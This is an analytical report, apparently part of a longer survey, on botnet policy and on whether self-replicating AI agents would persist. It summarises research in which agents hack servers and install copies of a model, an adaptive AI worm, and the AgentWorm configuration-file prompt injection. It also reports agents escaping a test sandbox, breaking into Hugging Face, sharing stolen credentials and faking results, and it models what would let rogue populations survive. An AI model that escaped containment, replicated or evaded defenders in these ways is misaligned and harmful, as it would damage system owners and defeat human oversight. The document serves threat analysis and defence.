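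Japan runs a programme called NOTICE to find vulnerable devices before criminals use them. Since February 2019, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, has tried common passwords on devices at Japanese internet addresses. Parliament first had to exempt the institute from the law against unauthorised access. When a login succeeds, the institute tells the internet provider, which contacts the customer.

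Unlike a sinkhole, which detects a camera only after infection, NOTICE can find one while there is still time to change the password. But it cannot reach most devices behind home routers, including the kind that Kimwolf infected, and it relies on owners to respond to a warning. People may also object to a government body logging in to their cameras, whatever its purpose.

Quarantine by internet providers puts more pressure on owners. In the experiment with a European provider, quarantined customers cleared Mirai faster than customers who received no notice. But quarantine reaches only devices that are already infected, and none of the product laws above requires it. Governments could require providers to act on infection reports, which would go further than the voluntary anti-botnet centres that had no detectable effect on Conficker, but governments would have to decide who should pay.

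The most direct remedy is to make owners retire unsupported devices. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to get rid of routers, firewalls and similar equipment that manufacturers no longer support. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list devices that CISA had identified as unsupported, and have a year to replace those whose support had already ended and 18 months to replace the rest. The order also covers equipment that contractors manage for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*.

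The reason, according to a fact sheet by US and British agencies published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, is that state hackers use such equipment to enter networks and stay there. The order can work because the agencies it covers own the devices, have budgets to replace them and must obey. None of these conditions applies to households. The nearest equivalent for them is an internet provider that owns its customers' routers and replaces the old ones.

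### Whether the laws have reduced infections

None of the infection counts from Mirai to Kimwolf isolates the effect of a law. Antonakakis et al. and Çetin et al. both finished measuring Mirai before any of these laws took effect.

The later growth of botnets does not show that the laws have failed. Nokia Deepfield's count of active devices rose eightfold in the year to June 2026, by which time the British law had been in force for two years. But the count is worldwide, most devices in Britain predated the law, and Kimwolf did not need to guess passwords.

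A useful study would scan devices of the same type in one country and compare those made shortly before a law took effect with those made shortly after. Comparing countries would be less reliable because manufacturers often sell the same model everywhere. If a British rule leads a company to give all its cameras unique passwords, cameras in countries without the rule improve too, so the comparison would understate the law's effect.

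## What replicating AI agents have done so far

Code Red, Conficker and Mirai carried instructions that a programmer had written in advance. In 2026 researchers demonstrated programs that use a language model to work out how to break into each machine and then install copies of themselves there. The researchers ran these programs only against machines set up for the tests.

### The parts of a replicating AI agent

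A replicating AI agent is a program driven by a language model that can install and start working copies of itself on other machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) divides this ability into hacking a machine and copying three things to it: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt, and its harness (the software that lets the model run commands). After installing these, the agent must also start the new copy and keep it running, so the full task has four parts.

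The weights make such an agent far larger than a typical worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the largest model that Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes, which would take at least 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. The receiving machine also needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU) to run the model. An agent on a weaker device, such as a camera, can send its prompts to a model on another computer, but it stops working if it loses contact with every computer running the model. A population of these agents can sustain itself only if some of them also install new copies of the model.

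A worm written with AI help is still a conventional worm. Slammer would have spread the same way if a language model had written it, and the same patch would have stopped it.

A message can also spread between AI assistants without anyone copying a model. For example, an email assistant may follow an instruction hidden in an incoming email and repeat that instruction in its replies. The assistants are already running, and their owners pay for the computing.

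Other agents act without authority but do not copy themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Tests of separate skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the steps that replication requires. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

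Those models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines they ran on. A 60% average overstates the chance of completing the whole process. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. UK AISI therefore does not claim that a model that passes every test could replicate from start to finish.

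UK AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but some models have tried under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under operational pressure.

### Copying a model from server to server

The May 2026 study by Air and colleagues tested the process from the break-in to a working copy. The researchers told an agent to break into a server running a deliberately vulnerable web application and install a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

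Researchers tested agents running on several versions of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, and on Claude and GPT models. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, which are private, so they installed Qwen instead.

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
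| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The first two columns leave out runs where the model refused the task. This is reasonable for estimating what a criminal could do, since fine-tuning can remove a downloadable model's safety training. The last column is closer to what an unmodified model would do with the prompts in the study.

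The Claude models improved at installing and starting the copy. Opus 4 already took control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 produced 29 in 36 runs. GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, again excluding refusals.

An agent running on Claude that installs Qwen has not copied itself. The first copy may be easy to make, but any further copying depends on Qwen's abilities. To test later generations, the researchers saved a successful copy of the larger Qwen model and had it attack another server with a different flaw. It succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). The next generation succeeded in 6 of 94 runs (6%), excluding another 327 in which it refused.

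In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt and did not intervene. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it made three copies, each running its own model. If each copy had to be made in a single attempt with a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would succeed one time in 27. The paper describes one such chain, which shows that a chain can succeed but not how often.

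The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a single, simple flaw, no defences and a stored password that gave access to the whole machine. The agents also knew which server to attack, and each server had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a test would probably be finding vulnerable servers with GPUs. They ended the chain after three copies, so their results provide little evidence of how long the copies would have lasted.

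### A worm on a simulated company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an agent into a virtual network of 33 machines with no internet connection. The machines included Windows and Linux computers and small connected devices, with various planted flaws. The agent did not know the network's layout or which flaws the machines had. It used a downloadable model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

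The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the agent gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws the agent correctly identified.

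The agent identified the flaw in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%. Attempts failed most often because the agent had written faulty attack code. Other copies could try the same machine again later, so the worm eventually took over many machines where earlier attacks had failed.

Once the agent controlled a machine, it started a copy 88% of the time, with considerable help from the researchers. The model made too many mistakes when it installed the software by itself, so they gave it ready-made tools for the job and left it to deal with problems the tools could not solve.

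The worm spread slowly, averaging about three new machines a day. Its rate was roughly constant at first, unlike Code Red's exponential growth, possibly because each agent reserved its target so that others would not attack it at the same time. This limits parallel attacks on such a small network.

An AI agent can also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. On three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, the agent gained control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It did not have to discover the flaws, because it had access to published information about them, including instructions for exploiting two of them. But nobody had to rewrite the worm to exploit them.

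Guan and colleagues say their results show that self-sustaining AI-driven threats are no longer theoretical. Their main experiment supports a weaker claim, because every copy of the worm used a model running on GPUs that the researchers provided. The worm did not have to install the model to spread. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, it installed the model and started a working copy in 69% of 32 attempts. The agent can evidently spread and install its own model, but these experiments did not show a population spreading for a week on computing power it had captured itself.

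They also did not show how well the worm would persist if defenders tried to remove it. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active defender. Guan and colleagues argue that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines, which is plausible but untested, since nobody cleaned any machines during the week.

### AgentWorm, a message that spreads between agents

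AgentWorm is a set of instructions that spreads between agents already running on their owners' computers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) tested it on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent persuades another to add the instructions to its configuration file. The second agent then follows them whenever it restarts and passes them on through shared chat channels.

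The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, several ways of delivering the instructions and three harmful tasks. A trial succeeded if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and passed the instructions on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. In 90 trials, the researchers checked the configuration file after five restarts, and the instructions were still there every time.

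The instructions could pass along a chain of up to five agents. They spread furthest through a web page or an add-on, which stayed the same at every step. When each agent had to write out the instructions itself, the wording became vaguer and the average chain was three agents long.

An optional OpenClaw setting reduced the success rate to zero. It confines an agent's actions to a temporary environment, so changes to the configuration file disappear at the end of the session. The researchers found 50 users' configurations on GitHub, and none had this setting turned on, though people who publish their configurations may not be typical.

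AgentWorm can infect only agents that people have already set up. It installs no model and starts no new agent, so it is not a replicating AI agent by the definition above.

### The projection that 95% of agents stay infected

Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model to project how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, so the infection rate, b, is five times the success rate from the trials. A cycle is one round of interaction and has no fixed length. They set the removal rate, g, at 0.05, meaning operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and also tried 0.5.

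For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, b is 5 × 0.40 = 2. The infected share should then settle at

1 − g/b = 1 − 0.05/2 = 97.5%

The paper gives about 95% because it first converts the two numbers into continuous rates, ln(1 + b) and −ln(1 − g). The table shows the results with and without this conversion.

| Model | b | g = 0.05, plain | g = 0.05, converted | g = 0.5, plain | g = 0.5, converted |
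|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.00 | 97.5% | 95% | 75% | 37% |
| Average of five models | 3.15 | 98.4% | 96% | 84% | 51% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 4.20 | 98.8% | 97% | 88% | 58% |

The conversion makes little difference when removal is slow, but it halves the result for Kimi-K2.5 when removal is fast. A third method, which counts in whole cycles and has each vulnerable agent hear from five randomly chosen agents, gives about 60% for Kimi-K2.5 at g = 0.5. The model therefore predicts a large infected population at that removal rate, but not a precise size.

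In Zhang and colleagues' equations, with the converted rates, the outbreak dies out if operators clean more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or more than 81% for Minimax-M2.5. This does not quite support their conclusion that frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent infection on this scale. Few operators would manage to clean that many agents, but that is a practical obstacle, not a result of the model.

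The 95% figure depends mainly on assuming that cleanup is slow. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and at b = 2 one agent could infect 40 others in that time. At b = 1, the plain formula would still give 95%. Nobody has measured how quickly operators would notice an infection or how many new agents a real infection contacts.

The projection also assumes that a cleaned agent is immediately vulnerable again. If operators turned on the protective setting after a cleanup, the SIR model would fit better and the infection would eventually disappear. The projection further assumes that any agent can contact any other, whereas real agents may communicate mostly within small groups.

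The success rates were measured under favourable conditions. An infected agent could make up to three attempts in a quiet test channel, with no people present to notice an odd request. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice. However, using the overall success rate to estimate spread can understate it, because some agents passed on the instructions without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 passed them on in 55% of trials, but its overall success rate was 40%.

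### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity exercises in an isolated environment. Some escaped to the internet and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the break-in.

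The agents clearly met the first part of the definition. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator access to other parts of its systems.

The agents also installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds, ran them and sent back the results. The script was not a copy of the agent, because it had no model and could not make decisions. It resembled an ordinary bot, with the agents as its operators. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no transfer of model weights to Hugging Face's machines.

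Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had started these agents for its own tests. The number involved grew as many found the board while working on their exercises, not because they replicated. They used it to share stolen passwords and methods of attack, which other agents then reused. This is closer to AgentWorm than to a worm that copies a model, although the agents were sharing information to solve their exercises rather than repeating a fixed message.

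Access could also outlast the agents that first gained it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on one of OpenAI's internal servers, and used them to regain administrator access. No program had to keep running there in the meantime.

OpenAI could stop the agents because they ran on its own computers. It began shutting down the exercises on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. If the agents had installed working copies of themselves on other companies' machines, those copies could have kept running after the shutdown.

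Outside checks of this account are limited. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the intrusion but not the incident on 19 July.

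### Populations outside tests

A self-sustaining population must replace the copies it loses without a person starting new ones or supplying computers for them. None of these studies and incident reports documents such a population outside a test.

A small population of replicating agents might be hard to notice. Air and colleagues point out that copying a model produces large file transfers and heavy GPU use, but that both are routine at companies that work with AI. A copied model that seldom searched for new targets could look like any other AI software on a busy server, whereas Slammer's constant scanning exposed every infected host.

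## Would replicating AI agents fade or entrench?

With no known case outside a test, predictions about how long a population of AI agents would last depend heavily on analogy. The argument from computer worms has four steps:

1. A population of copies lasts only if new copies appear at least as fast as old ones disappear.
2. For worms, the number of vulnerable machines, the effort people put into removal and the rate of reinfection decided which was faster.
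3. The same factors would decide it for AI agents.
4. The history of worms therefore indicates what would happen to AI agents.

Comparing replicating AI agents to past worms can lead someone to expect the agents to fade, if they have Slammer in mind, or to last for years, if they have Conficker in mind.

### The rogue replication threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) framed the debate. According to Air and colleagues, it treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

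*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that draws on METR's work, argues that replicating AI agents would entrench themselves, because shutting down servers would no longer stop a system that could replicate reliably, and copies that hid better, earned more money or resisted interference would displace the rest. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) thought the world was approaching a point of no return and wanted AI safety advocates to focus first on a non-proliferation treaty. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a similar warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets.

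Sceptics reply that fugitive agents would have to keep evading everyone looking for them while keeping up with the models of companies that have far more computing power. They see a greater danger in a misbehaving model that a company runs openly and trusts with sensitive work.

AI developers have also given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. These changes reflect the companies' priorities and are not evidence that a population of agents would die out.

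### How survival time decides the outcome

A population of AI agents, like a population of worms, grows when it gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka point out that new members need not be exact copies. Agents can also add to their population by using a stolen account to run more agents, or by recruiting an AI system that someone else has set up. The population loses members when defenders shut them down or when they run out of computing time.

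Suppose that each agent makes 0.2 successful copies a day, or one every five days. If it survives for three days on average, its reproduction number is

R0 = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

and the population dwindles. If the same agent survives for ten days, R0 is 2 and the population grows. These numbers, like those in the next table, are only illustrations. In the first case, a thousand agents would make about 1,500 more copies in total and be nearly gone after seven or eight weeks. In the second, the population would double every week until suitable machines became scarce.

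An agent that needs rare hardware copies itself more slowly, because it takes longer to find a suitable machine. In the table, the copying rate is assumed to be proportional to the number of vulnerable machines that can run the model.

| Machines that can run the model | Copies per day | R0 if agents last 3 days | R0 if agents last 10 days | R0 if agents last 30 days | Survival needed for R0 = 1 |
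|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 days |
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 days |
| Four times as many | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8 | 24 | 1.25 days |

If developers release an equally capable model that can run on four times as many machines, defenders have to remove each copy four times as fast to get the same result.

Published tests suggest very different copying rates. The worm that Guan and colleagues built took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, and after seven days it was running on about 20 machines. Each running agent made roughly a quarter of a copy per day on average. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, making three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, a pace of about 27 a day. Much of the difference is probably because the agents in the faster test did not have to search for targets.

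Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes an agent needs to copy itself with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant's 2024 report. Over ten days, an agent making 27 copies a day would have an R0 of about 270, while one making a copy every four days would have an R0 of 2.5. Defenders are therefore far too slow only if the agents have a steady supply of easy targets, which they are unlikely to find on the open internet.

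The median lifetime can also be a poor guide to spread, because a few long-lived agents can make most of the copies. Suppose that nine in ten agents last three days and the tenth, on a neglected server, lasts 100. The average is 12.7 days, so at 0.2 copies a day R0 is about 2.5, even though the median is only three days. Halving the response time on the well-run machines would lower R0 only to about 2.3, while finding the agents on neglected servers within three days would lower it to 0.6.

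### Agents that work together

In the examples so far, R0 does not depend on the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka show how cooperation could change this. Let κ be the average number of agents that each member adds when an attempt succeeds, and let μ be the share of the population lost in the time one attempt takes. Agents that work alone increase in number if their chance of success is above μ/κ, however many there are.

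If N agents work together, the model assumes that their chance of success rises with N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a group of N₀ agents, and β describes how much adding agents helps. The population shrinks if p(N) is below μ/κ and grows if it is above. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group raises the success rate only to about 12%. The rate reaches 20% at around 463 agents, and any larger population grows.

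Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In AI safety testing, a small group of agents could therefore fail to replicate in a laboratory even though a large group of the same agents would succeed. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of up to 16 agents, but the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

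The threshold would also help defenders. In the SIS model, a worm with an R0 above 1 grows back even after a cleanup that removes 99% of infections. In the example with a threshold of 463 agents, cutting the population from 1,000 to 400 would leave too few agents to replace their losses. So if agents are dangerous because they cooperate, a partial takedown could achieve more against them than against Conficker.

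### What the history of worms leaves out

The vulnerable pool, removal and reinfection explain much about Conficker and Slammer's long tail, but not every case in the second step of the argument. Code Red stopped because of a date in its program, and a domain name stopped the original WannaCry while many machines were still vulnerable. Kimwolf recovered from almost nothing because its operators infected devices from their own servers.

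An AI agent's instructions could affect it much as Code Red's calendar affected the worm. An agent told to finish a task and exit might disappear quickly even if nobody looked for it, whereas one told to keep copying itself would not. The instructions would matter less if agents misinterpreted them or changed them while copying themselves.

### Hardware that someone is paying for

The best reason to expect agents to fade is that they need expensive computers. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, a GPU that can run their smaller models, at $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent that occupies one uses $24 to $48 of computing a day. The two more powerful GPUs that their largest model needs would cost $120 to $192 a day. Whoever pays for the machine or wants to use it has a good reason to ask why it is busy, whereas Mirai's victims lost almost nothing they could see.

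The large size of a model's files barely slows replication if an agent takes days to find its next host and only 20 minutes to transfer them. The greater risk to the agent is that a large transfer is easier to notice. Air and colleagues still expect detection to be difficult, partly because their agents moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to search for.

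Guan and colleagues' design reduces the need for GPUs by letting infected cameras and office computers share the model on an infected GPU machine. They designated 5 of the 33 machines in their test network as GPU hosts. Sharing the model extends the worm's reach but also gives defenders an obvious target. In a real network with the same mix of machines, disconnecting the five GPU hosts would leave the other 28 unable to plan an attack unless they could reach a model elsewhere.

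Suitable hardware is also becoming more common. Guan and colleagues note that in the past four years manufacturers have shipped millions of GPUs of the classes used in their study. Air and colleagues say that their smaller models are small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card. They think only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but they expect that share to grow as models shrink.

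An agent might also rent its hardware. It would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to break even on one A100, and more to multiply. Honest work may not pay enough, because anyone else can offer the same service by renting the same GPU and running the same model, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of the computing. Fraud could pay better, but it draws the attention of banks and police. A renting agent also depends on a cloud provider and a payment company, and either can close its account. In this it is more like Shai-Hulud, which depended on npm, than Conficker, which could sit on a forgotten PC.

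Guan and colleagues emphasise that stolen computing costs the attacker nothing. Crawley and Tanaka see a precedent in cryptojacking, the use of hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals do make money this way, so heavy use of someone else's processor does not always lead to quick removal. But unlike a replicating AI agent, a mining program can run on almost any computer and doesn't need tens of gigabytes of model weights.

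### Whether patches would close the pool

The main argument that replicating AI agents would entrench is that an agent can look for a different way into each machine. Guan and colleagues argue that patching a fixed set of flaws was enough to interrupt earlier worms, but would close only one of an adaptive worm's many routes.

Suppose that an agent can use 20 flaws, each present on 5% of machines, and that the flaws occur independently. Then 64% of machines have at least one flaw. If every owner patched the same flaw, the share would fall only to 62%, whereas a worm that used that flaw alone would have no machines left to infect.

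In practice, flaws cluster on badly maintained machines, so the pool would be smaller than 64% and would consist largely of machines whose owners seldom fix anything. An agent could also try to trick people into giving it their passwords, which no software update prevents. Emotet already relied on people to open its email attachments, but a language model could write each person a different message.

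This argument understates how hard older worms were to stop. Conficker is still spreading 18 years after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploits. So agents would not need to find new flaws to persist, as long as enough owners left the old ones unpatched. New flaws would matter more for reaching well-run machines.

Guan and colleagues' experiment cannot show how large that advantage is, because every machine in it had a flaw. On a real network, the agent would spend much of its time attacking machines it could not enter. Those failed attacks might also attract attention, since they leave traces too.

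The neglected cameras and industrial PCs that sustained Mirai and Conficker would be less useful to an AI agent because they cannot run a large model. They could still relay traffic or hold stolen passwords, but a population of agents would need neglected GPU servers to survive without a working GPU host elsewhere. *Ollama in the Wild* found language-model servers exposed to the internet, so some candidates exist. However, a valuable server is less likely than an old camera to run for ten years without anyone checking it.

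### Whether defenders would try harder

Many people could ignore Conficker because it did little after 2009. A population of agents that stole money or shut down hospitals would provoke a much stronger response. Slammer's victims installed filters within an hour because the worm had made their networks unusable.

The response would depend on knowing what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants learned that uncontrolled agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week into the simulated crisis. Identifying the attacker was one of the main things they needed to do before they could plan an international response. In the illustration with an R0 of 2, the population would double during that week.

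*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers much more drastic measures: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics, a worldwide internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. No government would shut down the internet to remove a few thousand agents quietly using other people's GPUs.

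Defenders who increase their effort as the threat grows may therefore limit a population without eliminating it. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each agent faces the same risk of removal however many there are, but they acknowledge that larger populations might be easier to detect. If so, the population would stop growing when agents were lost as fast as they were added. If it fell below that size, it would attract less attention and could recover, as in an endemic equilibrium.

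Defenders would have some advantages at first. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of calls to its language model for each target, so it spread far more slowly than Slammer. It also produced recognisable network traffic and reused stolen passwords in a consistent way. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide it, and they warn that a real attacker could add them. Every machine in their test could reach every other, so they recommend dividing networks into small segments. They also recommend using AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but this helps only if someone then fixes them, which Conficker's victims failed to do.

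### Old models, new models and selection

A copied model does not improve when its developer releases a better one. An agent that relies on a 2026 model would eventually face defenders with much stronger tools, and attacks that once worked would fail more often. This should reduce its copying rate.

The agent could, however, replace its model with a newer one. Air and colleagues tested two Qwen models with the same number of parameters. The older one produced no working copies in 25 runs, excluding refusals, and its successor produced four in 31. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent could become more capable without more hardware. But the new model might refuse to continue, as Qwen models often did in the tests.

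An outdated agent can survive if its hosts are even more outdated. Conficker lasted because some PCs were never updated. Similarly, an old agent on a neglected server would not have to defeat the best current defences.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that selection will make the agents harder to remove. Selection requires copies that differ and pass on their differences. Agents with identical model weights can still differ in their prompts, saved notes and software. Guan and colleagues' worm, for example, could modify its own code.

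WannaCry shows that something like selection can happen without intelligence. In Sophos's detections, broken copies that could not encrypt anything almost entirely replaced the original. Selection among AI agents might likewise favour copies that nobody notices, which would make them persistent but not necessarily more destructive. Agents that had to pay for their own hardware would face a different pressure, because idle copies would earn no money.

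### Populations without a central server

Each copy in Air and colleagues' tests ran its own model, so disabling one did not stop the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, notes that once copies are running on many organisations' computers, no single party has the authority to shut them all down. The company that first deployed them might still be held responsible for what they did.

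GameOver Zeus had no central server, and nobody had authority over all of Conficker's domains. Defenders still took control of both botnets' communications, but they left most of the infected computers for their owners to clean up. Cutting the bots off from their operators helped because bots do little harm without orders, whereas an AI agent may keep acting after it loses contact with its operator.

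Agents that never communicated would give defenders no network to infiltrate, but they also could not share stolen passwords or divide up work. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population that depends on cooperation could start to shrink if defenders cut the links between its members, even while every agent was still running.

Some copies would also get the model from an outside source. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine it was already on. Hugging Face could block such downloads, but agents could still copy the files from one another.

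### A botnet with its operator built in

Defenders would face some of the same problems with AI agents as with worms, or with any other program that spreads by breaking into computers. Deleting an agent without closing off the way it got in would leave the machine open to reinfection, and a few neglected machines could keep a population going after most owners had cleaned theirs.

Worms are a weaker comparison for AI agents that can change themselves. Conficker could spread without its operators but could not change without them, and Mirai's descendants changed only because people rewrote them. A capable AI agent could spread and change without an operator. It would resemble a botnet whose operator is copied along with the malware, so arresting the person who launched it might not stop it from adapting.

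The same factors may govern worms and agents, but an agent could change them as it spread, by finding new flaws to enlarge the pool of vulnerable machines or by hiding to delay its removal. This is the main difficulty in moving from the third step of the argument to the fourth. Conficker's decline of 37% a year reflects how owners treated a program that stayed the same, so it cannot be used to forecast what would happen to an agent that reacts to them.

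Current agents are much less capable than a skilled human operator. Guan and colleagues' worm, for instance, needed ready-made tools and often wrote faulty code. In the near term, people who deliberately release replicating agents may matter more than agents that replicate on their own initiative. Air and colleagues treat these as separate threats and note that a rogue agent running on a private model would first have to obtain its own weights, whereas a criminal can download a public model.

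With a human operator, a population can last even if its reproduction number is below 1. Take the agents that make 0.2 copies a day and survive for three days, and suppose that someone launches ten new ones every day. The population settles where launches and copies together equal losses:

10 / (1/3 − 0.2) = 75 agents

Those 75 agents would dwindle to one in about a month without the launches. Continued launches would keep the population going until someone stopped the operator, and anyone else with the files could start it again.
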